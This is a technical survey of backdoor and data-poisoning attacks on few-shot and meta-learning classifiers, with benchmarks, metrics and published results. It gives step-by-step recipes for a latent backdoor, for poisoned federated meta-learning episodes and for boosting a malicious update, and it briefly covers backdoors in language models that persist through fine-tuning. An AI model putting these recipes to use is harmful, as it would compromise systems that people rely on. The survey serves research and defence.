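# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on few-shot and meta-learning systems

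## Few-shot learning, episodes and backdoor attacks

Few-shot learning is the branch of machine learning that builds classifiers for new classes from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier needs hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures of each class, and its list of classes is fixed once training ends. A few-shot classifier is first trained at length on other classes, then has to recognise new ones from perhaps one or five pictures of each. The method suits problems where labelled data are scarce. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) give rare species and medical diseases as examples in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*

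In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training so that the model performs normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. This is fairly straightforward against an ordinary classifier, because the victim uses the poisoned model as trained. Few-shot systems add a step after training, called adaptation, in which they build a new classifier for each new set of classes. Adaptation can weaken a backdoor from the earlier training, leave it intact, or create one where none existed.

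### One episode, step by step

Few-shot systems train and test on small classification tasks. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. An episode is one such task whose classes are drawn at random.

In a 5-way 5-shot episode, the software picks five classes from a large pool, say wolf, trumpet, crab, bookshop and bus, and numbers them 1 to 5. It draws five photographs of each, and these 25 labelled images form the support set. It then draws more photographs of the same classes for the query set. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used 16 per class in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, for a total of 80 query images. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) describe the simplest version in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, where the model sees 25 examples and must classify a 26th. The learner uses the support set to produce a five-way classifier (the adaptation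 step), which then assigns each query image to one of the five outputs.

Meta-training runs over many such episodes, each with a new draw of five classes, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on the query images. This favours parameters that adapt well over parameters that only fit the current five classes. Chen and colleagues ran 40,000 episodes for their 5-shot models. Meta-testing runs episodes on classes not used in meta-training, and the model's score is its average query accuracy over several hundred episodes. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) based this regime on the principle that "test and train conditions must match".

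Episodic training differs most sharply from ordinary classifier training in how it numbers the classes. An ordinary network has one output per class, and the output for "wolf" keeps that meaning throughout training. In episodic training, wolf may be class 1 in one episode, class 4 in another, and absent from the next hundred. A pool of 64 training classes yields about 7.6 million sets of five, each with 120 possible orderings. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) explains that without this reshuffling, the weights would slowly learn fixed links between classes and labels. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, compare the random order to an encryption key. Only the support set reveals the key, so a query image on its own leaves all five outputs equally likely.

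Rajendran and colleagues also measured the effect of a key that never changes. They trained 5-way 1-shot models on mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, with the classes in fixed groups and a fixed order. Accuracy on new classes was 30%. Shuffling the order within the same groups raised it to 43%, and drawing fresh groups as well raised it to 46%, so most of the gain came from changing the order rather than from the greater variety of tasks. On the easier Omniglot benchmark, their models reached 98% even with a fixed order if training stopped early enough.

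Episodic learning complicates backdoor attacks because the class assigned to each output changes from episode to episode. In an ordinary road-sign classifier, output 3 might always mean "speed limit", so an attacker can poison the model to associate a trigger with that output. In an episodic learner, the attacker has to tie the trigger to features that adaptation will later map to the desired class, or attack the support set, where the class numbering is already fixed.

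### Five adaptation rules

Five learners appear repeatedly as attack targets in this research. They differ in how they turn a support set into a classifier, and therefore in how much of their earlier training a new support set can overwrite.

**MAML.** Model-agnostic meta-learning comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It searches for a starting point from which a few steps of gradient descent produce a good classifier. Write θ for the network's weights at that starting point and L for the classification loss. For task i, the inner step adapts the weights to the support set:

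θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇L(supportᵢ; θ)

Here α is a step size, and the learner may repeat the step several times. The outer objective then judges the adapted weights on the query set and chooses the starting point accordingly:

minimise over θ the sum over tasks of L(queryᵢ; θ′ᵢ)

The outer update changes θ and discards the adapted weights. Because θ′ᵢ depends on θ through a gradient, the full method has to compute second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation. A first-order version ignores them and is almost as accurate. On 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet, Finn and colleagues report 48.07% accuracy for the first-order version and 48.70% for the full method.

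**Reptile.** Nichol and colleagues simplified the procedure further. Reptile samples a task, trains on it for k ordinary gradient steps to reach adapted weights θ̃, and moves the starting point part of the way towards them. With n tasks at a time, it averages the movements:

θ ← θ + ε · (1/n) · Σᵢ (θ̃ᵢ − θ)

When ε equals 1, the new starting point is the mean of the adapted weights. Reptile needs no separate query set during meta-training. With k = 1 it reduces to ordinary training on all tasks mixed together, but with more steps the update differs. Nichol and colleagues expanded the update as a Taylor series and found two main terms. One lowers the average loss over tasks. The other increases the agreement between gradients from different batches of the same task, so that a step on some examples also helps on the rest. MAML's update contains the same two terms, with more weight on the second.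 In their 5-way benchmark runs, Reptile took five or eight inner steps per task in meta-training but 50 in meta-testing, so adapting to a clean support set can change the weights considerably more.

**Prototypical networks.** These learners take no gradient steps at adaptation. In the design of Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, a feature extractor f turns each image into a vector of features, and each class receives a prototype, the mean of its support vectors:

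cₖ = mean of f(x) over the support images x of class k

A query image x belongs to class k with probability proportional to exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)), where d is the squared Euclidean distance, so the model picks the class with the nearest prototype cₖ. Snell and colleagues show that this amounts to a linear classifier with weights 2cₖ and bias −cₖ·cₖ. The support set therefore directly determines the classifier head, the last part of the model. They also found that training on harder episodes helps, and used 20 classes per training episode for 5-way 5-shot tests.

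**Matching networks.** The earlier design of Vinyals and colleagues keeps every support image separate. The prediction for a query image x is a weighted vote:

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

Each yᵢ is the label of support image xᵢ, and the attention weight a(x, xᵢ) grows with the cosine similarity between the features of the query x and those of xᵢ. A softmax makes the weights sum to one. In a 5-way 5-shot task, all 25 support images contribute to the prediction, and those most similar to the query contribute most. Matching and prototypical networks are equivalent when each class has one support image and both networks use the same distance measure.

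Chen and colleagues included **Baseline++** to test whether episodes are necessary. It trains an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once, with a fixed output for each. For a new task, it freezes the feature extractor and trains a new head on the support set for 100 iterations. The head holds one weight vector wⱼ per class and scores an image x by the cosine similarity between its features f(x) and wⱼ. Using this score in the first phase pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Because Baseline++ involves no meta-training, it is a useful control for any claim that episodes themselves affect backdoors.

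MAML and Reptile can update every weight in the network when adapting to a clean support set, but only for a limited number of steps from the meta-trained initialization. Prototypical and matching networks update no weights during adaptation, and Baseline++ replaces only the head. If poisoned training has left a trigger detector in the feature extractor of any of these last three learners, adaptation does not remove it.

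### Omniglot and mini-ImageNet

Most of the experiments use two benchmarks. The first, Omniglot, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 images of each character, each drawn by a different person. Researchers usually shrink the images to 28 by 28 pixels and treat rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as additional classes. The common split of 1,200 characters for training therefore gives 4,800 training classes.

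Mini-ImageNet is a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection: 100 classes with 600 colour images each, at 84 by 84 pixels. Vinyals and colleagues, who created it, trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Later work mostly follows a different division into 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. (Finn and colleagues give the figures as 64, 12 and 24, so the split is worth checking before one compares results.)

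The table gives 5-way accuracies, in per cent, for the five learners with small four-layer networks. The Reptile row comes from Nichol and colleagues. The other four rows come from Chen and colleagues, who ran those models in a common setup.

| Model | Omniglot, 1-shot | Omniglot, 5-shot | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 98.6 | 99.5 | 46.5 | 62.7 |
| Reptile | 95.4 | 98.9 | 47.1 | 62.7 |
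| Prototypical networks | 98.0 | 99.2 | 44.4 | 64.2 |
| Matching networks | 97.8 | 99.4 | 48.1 | 63.5 |
| Baseline++ | 95.4 | 99.4 | 48.2 | 66.4 |

Omniglot leaves almost no room for improvement, which is why Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) built a replacement dataset in *OmniPrint*. Omniglot's images are black-and-white characters centred on a blank field, and two drawings of the same character overlap a good deal. Vinyals and colleagues found that comparing raw pixels, without any learning, gets 63.2% on 5-way 5-shot Omniglot. The same method gets 26.6% on mini-ImageNet, little better than guessing. Its photographs of one class differ in background, viewpoint and lighting, and a learner has only 64 training classes to learn which differences matter.

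The description "nearly solved" applies to the usual form of the Omniglot task. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, complained that researchers had adopted easier splits of the dataset and neglected its other tasks. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most papers draw the characters in an episode from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart.

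The low mini-ImageNet scores come from small networks trained only on the benchmark's own classes. In 5-shot tests by Chen and colleagues, using a deeper network raised the score of Baseline++ from 66.4% to 75.7% and that of prototypical networks from 64.2% to 73.7%. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023) evaluates a model on mini-ImageNet without meta-training on it, so the table provides little evidence about how systems with broad pre-training perform.

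If an attack lowered clean accuracy by a few points, the drop would be obvious on Omniglot. On mini-ImageNet, some of it could be mistaken for ordinary error, because the unattacked model already misclassifies a third or more of the images.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, classify attacks by when the attacker intervenes. An evasion attack alters an input to a model that has already been trained, usually by changes too small to notice. A poisoning attack alters the training data and needs no access to later inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a weakness during training and later activates it by adding the trigger to an input. In a few-shot system, an attacker can tamper with two sets of images at test time, the support set and the query set. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, in *Adversarial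 Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, count changes to the query set as evasion and changes to the support set as poisoning.

The standard example of a backdoor in ordinary classification comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random portion of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label, and trained on the mixture. They repeated this for all 90 combinations of true and false digit labels. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of the digits with the bright pixel. Poisoned images making up a tenth of the training set were enough to achieve this.

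The second attack was on a detector for American road signs, with a yellow square the size of a sticky note as one of the triggers. The attackers wanted the detector to classify stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, which makes "stop" the backdoor class and "speed limit" the target class. The poisoned detector misread 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. It also misread a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a yellow note on it.

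BadNets is a dirty-label attack because it depends on images with wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the images, and every label is correct.

Gu and colleagues then tested a setting close to few-shot adaptation. A user downloads a poisoned detector for American traffic signs and retrains it for Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and trains the rest from scratch on clean Swedish data. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger, whereas a network retrained from a clean detector scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Accuracy fell on triggered signs because some groups of neurons in the kept layers responded only to the trigger, and still did so in the Swedish network. When the attackers multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before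 releasing the model, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs.

The backdoor thus survived a change of classes but was weaker. The Swedish experiment measured only the drop in accuracy and set no target class, so it does not show whether an attacker can choose the output of a classifier whose classes were defined after the poisoning. The user also had a full Swedish training set, many times larger than a support set.

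### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe the outcome of a backdoor attack. The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Benign accuracy is the attacked model's accuracy on clean inputs. Both are needed. If the target class is "speed limit", a model that labels every input "speed limit" has an ASR of 100%, but any victim who tests it on a few clean images will reject it.

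In few-shot work, the ASR also needs a baseline, because a 5-way classifier must put every query image into one of five classes. If the query set holds equal numbers of each class and the trigger has no effect, a target class chosen at random receives 20% of the images on average, however accurate the model is. An ASR of 25% in a 5-way task is therefore close to the result expected without an attack, but it would be alarming in a classifier with a thousand classes.

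The baseline changes if the experimenters exclude images that truly belong to the target class, since classifying those correctly is not a success for the attacker. The baseline then reflects only the model's ordinary errors. A learner with 64% accuracy misclassifies 36% of the remaining images, and spreading those errors over four wrong classes gives a baseline of about 9%. On Omniglot, with 99% accuracy, the baseline is about 0.25%. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which images were included, and the safest comparison is with the same model before the attack.

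### Where poison can enter

A few-shot system offers an attacker three points of entry, two before adaptation and one during it.

The earliest place to insert poison is the meta-training data. If an attacker adds triggered images to the pool of training classes, they recur over many episodes, sometimes in the support set and sometimes in the query set, with class numbers that change between episodes. The victim later adapts the finished model to clean examples, as the user of the Swedish detector did. Researchers disagree about how realistic this attack is, though the answer may depend on the victim. Liu and colleagues consider it unlikely, because practitioners tend to use public datasets from official websites or pre-trained models from a trustworthy source. Gu and colleagues looked at how people obtained pre-trained models in 2017 and concluded that an attacker could often substitute a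 poisoned one.

When participants train a model together, an attacker can also poison it through a model update. In federated learning, the data stays on the participants' devices. Each participant trains locally and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, a malicious participant controls its data, its labels and its update, though it sees only a small part of the training set. Some systems also encrypt individual updates for privacy, so the server cannot inspect them. Attacks on federated meta-learning, which date from 2020, exploit the malicious participant's position.

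The last point of entry is the support set, the examples from which a finished model adapts. The attacker alters these examples without touching meta-training. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, and Oldewage and colleagues used this method to ruin a model's accuracy before others used it to plant backdoors. The attack is plausible because examples can be scarce, and someone who needs five pictures of a rare disease but cannot collect them may accept pictures from a stranger.

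Support sets are so small that poisoning even a few images produces a high poisoning rate. In a 5-way 5-shot task, one poisoned image per class is 5 of 25 images, or 20%. According to Liu and colleagues, attacks on ordinary classifiers usually stay below 10%. For clean-label attacks, they also give a rate of 20% when only one image of the target class is poisoned, although that is 4% of the support set. In a 1-shot task, a single poisoned image is the only example the learner has of its class.

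Each image therefore has a large influence. In a prototypical network with five support images per class, each one determines a fifth of its class's prototype, and there is no large body of clean data to dilute it. But poisoned images are also harder to hide. A tenth of a digit dataset is thousands of images, which nobody will look through, whereas a support set of 25 images fits on one screen, where the victim can easily see a wrong label or a coloured square.

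## 2019: backdoors that survive a change of classes

The traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues poisoned still reacted to its trigger after retraining for Swedish signs, but their experiment did not test whether an attacker could choose which class the new network predicted. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) showed that a backdoor could make a later classifier predict a chosen class, even though the released model did not have that class. The attacker had to know the future class, and the later user had to leave most of the network's layers unchanged. Research on MAML from the same year suggests that its adaptation nearly meets the second condition on its own.

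### Why a new head breaks an ordinary backdoor

The head of an ordinary classifier holds one set of weights per class. In BadNets poisoning, the earlier layers learn features that respond to the trigger, and the head learns to associate those features strongly with the target class. A user who replaces the head and trains the new one on clean images removes that association. The trigger features remain, but clean images do not activate them, so the new head does not learn to associate them with any class. Adding the trigger then still disturbs the classification, but the attacker no longer controls which class it favors.

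The Swedish results fit this account. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy on all five classes of sign. On warning signs, a network without the backdoor also lost 17 percentage points, so the sticker itself caused part of the drop.

Episodic training changes the order of classes between tasks, which also breaks the link between trigger and target class in MAML, even though MAML carries its head from one task to the next. A backdoor that maps the trigger to output 3 might survive a few adaptation steps, but the attacker could not know which class that output would represent. Prototypical and matching networks have no fixed output to poison.

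### Two meanings of "new classes"

The claim that a backdoor works on new classes can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the target class is new to the model, but the attacker expects it to appear in a later task and has images of it. The attacker can then train the model to give triggered images the same features as images of the target class.

In the stronger sense, the trigger has to work among classes the attacker never saw, so the attacker has no target features to copy. A trigger can still push every image into the same unusual region of feature space, but the victim's support set determines which class lies nearest to that region. The attacker can therefore cause errors but cannot choose which class the model predicts.

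In an extreme example, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in a network's design instead of its weights (*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*). They added a connection from the input image to a late layer, with a fixed formula that detects a small checkerboard and sends large values into the layer. The backdoor survived retraining from scratch on a face dataset, where the trigger cut accuracy to chance. But the attackers could not choose the class that triggered images would be assigned to, because they did not know what weights would follow the altered layer. In a test with German and Belgian traffic signs, the network assigned all triggered images to one class, and that class changed during fine-tuning.

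### How often the target class appears

An attack of the weaker kind can succeed only if the victim's task includes the target class. If a 5-way task draws its classes at random from a pool of C, each class has the same chance of being among the five:

P(target is in the task) = 5/C

This is 7.8% with the 64 training classes of mini-ImageNet and 0.42% with 1,200 Omniglot characters, or 0.10% if rotated Omniglot characters count as separate classes.

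Published success rates can leave this factor out. Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, whose attack enters through a participant's model update, state that the target must be present in the victim's task, and they measured success only on episodes that contained it. This is a sensible way to find out whether a backdoor works at all. To estimate how often it would work over random tasks, one has to multiply:

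ASR over all tasks = (5/C) × ASR when the target is present

Tasks without the target contribute nothing, because the classifier has no output for it. The table shows the formula's results for a hypothetical attack with an ASR of 90% and for a trigger with no effect, where the baseline ASR is 20%.

| Pool of classes | C | Target present | 90% ASR becomes | 20% baseline becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
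| mini-ImageNet, test | 20 | 25% | 22.5% | 5% |
| mini-ImageNet, training | 64 | 7.8% | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Omniglot, test | 418 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| Omniglot, training | 1,200 | 0.42% | 0.38% | 0.08% |

The baseline shrinks by the same factor as the ASR, so comparing a scaled ASR of 7% with an unscaled baseline of 20% would be a mistake.

The attack is less likely to succeed if the trigger works only on images of one backdoor class and the victim classifies only images from the task's own five classes. The task must then include both the backdoor class and the target class, which happens in about 0.5% of tasks drawn from a pool of 64 classes. An attacker who can submit an image of any kind avoids this restriction. Preparing several targets also improves the attacker's chances. With five targets, at least one appears in 34% of tasks drawn from 64 classes and 2.1% of tasks drawn from 1,200.

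The factor 5/C applies when classes are sampled at random, as on a benchmark, but people who build classifiers do not choose classes that way. A company that sets up face recognition at its entrance, for example, will enrol its own staff. If the attacker knows that a certain manager works there, the target is almost certainly among the classes, and the ASR measured with the target present applies without scaling. If the attacker is less sure, their estimate of the probability that the target is present replaces 5/C.

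### The latent backdoor, step by step

Yao and colleagues studied transfer learning, in which a user downloads a large "teacher" model, replaces its last layer and trains a "student" model for a different set of classes. The user usually freezes the early layers, so training doesn't change their weights. Suppose the attacker wants a future face-recognition system to mistake anyone wearing the trigger for a particular person who is not among the teacher's classes. The attack has five steps.

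1. The attacker retrains the teacher on pictures of the target person and of other people, with a temporary head that includes the target as a class.
2. The attacker picks a layer inside the network and computes a trigger for it. The trigger is a square in the bottom right corner covering 4% of the image. Write F(x) for the output of the chosen layer, x+Δ for image x with its corner replaced by the pattern Δ, and t for a clean picture of the target. The attacker searches for the pattern that minimises the sum of ‖F(x+Δ) − F(t)‖² over all pairs of x and t.
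3. The attacker adjusts the network's weights to bring the features closer still. The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus λ‖F(x+Δ) − φ‖², where φ is the mean of F(t) over the target pictures and λ sets the balance between the two terms.
4. The attacker puts the teacher's original last layer back. The model now has no output for the target.
5. The attacker releases the model with advice on which layers to freeze, and makes sure that these include every layer up to the chosen one.

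If the student's classes include the target, the victim completes the backdoor by training the new head on clean images. The head learns to map the target's features to the target's output, whatever that output's number. Triggered images produce nearly the same features at the frozen layer, so the student classifies them as the target too.

The vector φ has the same form as a class prototype in a prototypical network. If such a network used the poisoned layer as its feature extractor, a triggered image's features should be close to the target's prototype in any episode that included the target class. Yao and colleagues did not test few-shot learners, so this is a prediction from the design.

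They tested four tasks. In the first, the teacher recognised the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the student recognised 5 to 9. In the second, the classes changed from German to American traffic signs, and in the third, from one group of well-known faces to another. In the fourth, the student started from a face-recognition model and learned to identify people by their irises.

| Student task | Classes | Frozen layers | Target images | ASR (%) | ASR with one target image (%) | Clean accuracy, poisoned / clean teacher (%) |
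|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 / 96.0 |
| Traffic signs | 17 | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 / 84.7 |
| Faces | 65 | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 / 97.4 |
| Irises | 520 | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 / 90.4 |

The triggered images came from outside the student's classes, so none belonged to the target. Random answers would still give an ASR of 20% on the digit task, so the 46.6% from a single target image is less impressive than the 78.6% among 520 irises. The iris task is also the closest to few-shot learning, with about 16 pictures per person. Yao and colleagues describe clean accuracy as comparable to that of students from a clean teacher, but the face student lost more than five points.

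The attack also worked when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the victim's. The ASR was 100% with smartphone photographs of American stop signs. It was 90.8% with irises cropped from online portraits, against a system that eight volunteers trained on their own photographs. In a third test, the attackers did not know who a future president would be, so they planted backdoors for several politicians at once to raise the chance of including the right one. The ASR stayed near 100% for up to three targets but fell to 60% with nine.

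The attack depends on the user leaving the early layers frozen. In the face model, the attackers tied the trigger to the fourteenth of 16 layers, and the attack success rate dropped to 0% when the user's training changed any earlier layer. The attackers could not tie the trigger to a much earlier layer, because those layers produce tens of thousands of values per image and the optimisation usually failed to converge.

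Retraining more layers was the only one of four tested defences that worked without too great a loss of accuracy. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one class, reconstructed a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images, but by the time it had stopped the attack, clean accuracy was below 11.5%. Blurring the input brought the ASR under 20% only when accuracy had fallen below 65%. Retraining all the layers needs a lot of data, though, and people usually turn to transfer learning because they have little, a problem that is far worse with a support set of 25 images.

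### What MAML's adaptation leaves unchanged

MAML's adaptation can change every weight, which could make it safer than a model with frozen layers. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) examined how much adaptation changes in practice. They trained MAML in the usual way on mini-ImageNet, then froze some layers at test time. With all four convolutional layers frozen, so that only the head could adapt, 5-way 1-shot accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3%, and 5-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%.

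They also compared each layer's output before and after adaptation, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9, while the head, which has to learn each task's class order, scored below 0.5. The pattern was already present 10,000 iterations into training.

If the other layers hardly adapt, MAML might not need to adapt them at all. Raghu and colleagues tested this with ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the head in both training and testing. On mini-ImageNet, ANIL reached 46.7% accuracy in 1-shot tasks and 61.5% in 5-shot tasks, close to MAML's results. On 20-way Omniglot it did better than MAML, reaching 96.2% in 1-shot tasks compared with MAML's 93.7%.

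A trigger detector in MAML's feature extractor should therefore survive adaptation almost as well as one in a frozen network. A plausible explanation is that the support set is clean, so it provides no evidence that the response to the trigger is an error, and the extractor's features already suit the clean images, so the gradients reaching those layers are small.

The prediction has limits. Raghu and colleagues tested no backdoors and measured similarity on clean images, so a small change in the weights could still affect triggered ones. Other learners also rely less on existing features. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a variant that adapts the feature extractor and keeps the head fixed, outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different dataset. A backdoor in the feature extractor should be less likely to survive BOIL's adaptation.

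### How long backdoors last under further training

Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model far more than a few adaptation steps do. Goldblum and colleagues, summarizing the early work, conclude that a basic backdoor can still do harm if the user retrains only the last layer, but that fine-tuning the whole model virtually eliminates it. Later studies mostly support this conclusion, with some large exceptions.

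*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) measured how many updates a backdoor survives. The researchers poisoned a model's training data once, then repeatedly fine-tuned the model on clean images that changed slightly each time, for instance digits rotated a further four degrees. The classes stayed the same. Three kinds of backdoor, each with an initial ASR of at least 99%, faded over the next 14 updates while clean accuracy held steady. Backdoors with conspicuous triggers lasted longer, and larger changes in the data made backdoors fade faster.

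The speed also depended on the learning rate. A constant rate of 0.5 removed the backdoors but reduced clean accuracy on a set of colour photographs from 92% to 60%. A schedule that climbed to 0.5 and then fell back to zero removed most backdoors in a single update and kept accuracy at 91%. Li and colleagues also proved that, for a loss with a single minimum, enough clean fine-tuning brings the weights arbitrarily close to those of an unpoisoned model, and that more poisoned data requires more steps. The loss of a deep network has more than one minimum, and in the experiments, poisoning beyond a certain share of the data made the backdoor disappear sooner.

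Adding new tasks has a similar effect. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, trained a network on five tasks in a row and planted ordinary backdoors during the first. These failed after two or three more tasks. But the weights of some neurons that mattered for the first task hardly changed afterwards, moving by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. Backdoors tied to stable parts of the network persisted. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found the same contrast in models that control robots. After the user's fine-tuning, backdoors in modules that change little had an average ASR of 95.3%, compared with 10.8% for those in modules that change a lot. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that methods that stop language models from forgetting earlier tasks can also protect backdoors.

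Retraining the layers that contain a backdoor does not always remove it. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the attack altered only the fully connected layers, and the defender fine-tuned those same layers on about 500 clean images. On one photograph dataset, the attack success rate stayed above 99% for two architectures and fell from 93.5% to 40.3% for a third. On a dataset of house numbers, the third architecture's rate fell to 3.1%. The class list did not change in these tests, so they show how well a backdoor can survive in a head that the user keeps, whereas many few-shot learners build a new one.

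In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found that the latent backdoor worked poorly after full fine-tuning. When a user fine-tuned the whole network to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, the ASR was 2.3%, about what random answers would give. In a two-class tumour task the same attack seemed to reach 57%, but that figure included images that already belonged to the target class or that the model already assigned to it. The trigger changed the answer to the target for only 1.9% of images.

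Jin and colleagues' own attack, which poisons a pre-trained encoder, reached 87% on the aerial photographs. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the model to imitate possible victims, then searches for one trigger that works on all of them. Next, the attacker trains the model on the clean task and the backdoor together, and finally suppresses the backdoor until the victim's fine-tuning reactivates it. Jin and colleagues suggest that learning both together places the backdoor in features that the clean task needs, so later training is less likely to overwrite them.

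This attack still works on new classes only in the weaker sense. The attacker had chosen "parking lot" as the target and had suitable pictures of it. The backdoor carried over to a victim who used a different collection of aerial photographs that also included parking lots. There, the trigger changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87% of images from other classes. Knowing the class was not enough when the victim's pictures looked too different from the attacker's. With a backdoor built on photographs of house numbers, the trigger changed 45% of answers when the victim fine-tuned on similar photographs, but only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten versions of the same ten digits.

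## 2020: poisoned meta-training and what adaptation fails to remove

Feature reuse in MAML suggests that a backdoor should survive adaptation, but the 2019 studies did not plant one in a meta-learner. Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri did so in 2020, and Chen, Babakniya and colleagues extended the experiments in 2022 in *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*. They found that adapting the model to clean examples mostly failed to remove the backdoor. A backdoor from a single malicious update still worked after 50 to 100 rounds of clean meta-training, and survived ten times the usual amount of adaptation. The researchers measured the attack success rate only on tasks made of classes from meta-training, so they did not test whether the backdoor works when the target class is new to the model.

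### Federated meta-learning with Reptile

In ordinary federated learning, all participants train one classifier with one list of classes. This doesn't suit face recognition on personal phones, where one user wants to recognise friends and another relatives. In federated meta-learning, users train on episodes drawn from their own classes and share only the initial model that each of them adapts.

Chen and colleagues used Reptile as the learner. A round of training has four steps.

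1. The server picks some of the users and sends them the shared weights θ.
2. Each chosen user i draws 5-way episodes from their own data and runs Reptile on them, which produces new weights θᵢ.
3. The user sends back the difference, uᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
4. The server adds the differences to the shared weights, using factors αᵢ that can favour users with more data:

θ ← θ + Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ

Each user has different classes and draws a new set of five for every episode, so the attacker cannot rely on a fixed output number. The backdoor must still produce the attacker's intended class after the user has adapted the model.

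### How the attacker builds an episode

The attacker is one of the users and runs the same algorithm on poisoned data. They choose a target class and one or more backdoor classes, and collect pictures of each. In Chen and colleagues' example, the attacker finds photographs online of another user's friend (the target class) and of a few impostors (the backdoor classes). The attacker wants the other user's phone to accept an impostor as the friend.

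For each episode, the attacker draws four classes at random and adds the target class as the fifth. The four random classes contain clean, correctly labeled images so that the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. The attacker fills the target class with genuine images of the target and triggered images of a backdoor class, all labeled as the target, which makes this a dirty-label attack. On Omniglot the ratio of triggered to genuine images was 2 to 3, so a 10-shot episode would contain four triggered drawings and six genuine ones. On mini-ImageNet the ratio was 1 to 2, so a 15-shot episode would contain five triggered images and ten genuine ones.

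Because the other four classes keep changing, training on such episodes favours weights that give triggered images and genuine target images similar features. Once a victim's adaptation links those features to an output, the model should also assign triggered images to that output.

The target is always the fifth output in the attacker's episodes, so the attacker's model could also take a shortcut and simply learn to connect the trigger with output 5. That would fool a victim only if the target were also the fifth class in the victim's task. Chen and colleagues do not give the target's position in their test tasks, so some of the measured success could come from the network's head instead of its features. Their later defence, which takes the shared head away from users, is relevant to this uncertainty.

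### How one update replaces the shared model

Averaging normally dilutes a malicious update. To prevent this, the attacker multiplies the update by a boosting factor λ before sending it. In the experiments, the server combined three updates per round and λ was 3. Suppose the three updates have equal weight, and write θₐ for the weights that the attacker reached in local training. The new shared model is then

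θ + ⅓ · 3(θₐ − θ) + ⅓u₂ + ⅓u₃ = θₐ + ⅓(u₂ + u₃)

The old weights θ cancel out, leaving the attacker's model plus a third of each clean update. The clean users had already trained the shared model to high accuracy before the attack, so their updates should be small, and everyone receives a model very close to the attacker's. Without boosting, the shared model would move only a third of the way towards θₐ.

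With m equal updates, a factor of λ moves the model λ/m of the way. Among 100 updates, a factor of 3 would move it 3% of the way. Complete replacement would take a factor of 100, which would make the update very conspicuous.

A server that can read each user's update can easily catch even boosting by a factor of 3. Chen and colleagues tested a server that takes the median of the submitted values for each weight instead of their average. Boosted values tend to be the largest or smallest of the three, so the median discards them. This stopped the attack on mini-ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and reduced accuracy only slightly. Systems that encrypt individual updates can't use this defense.

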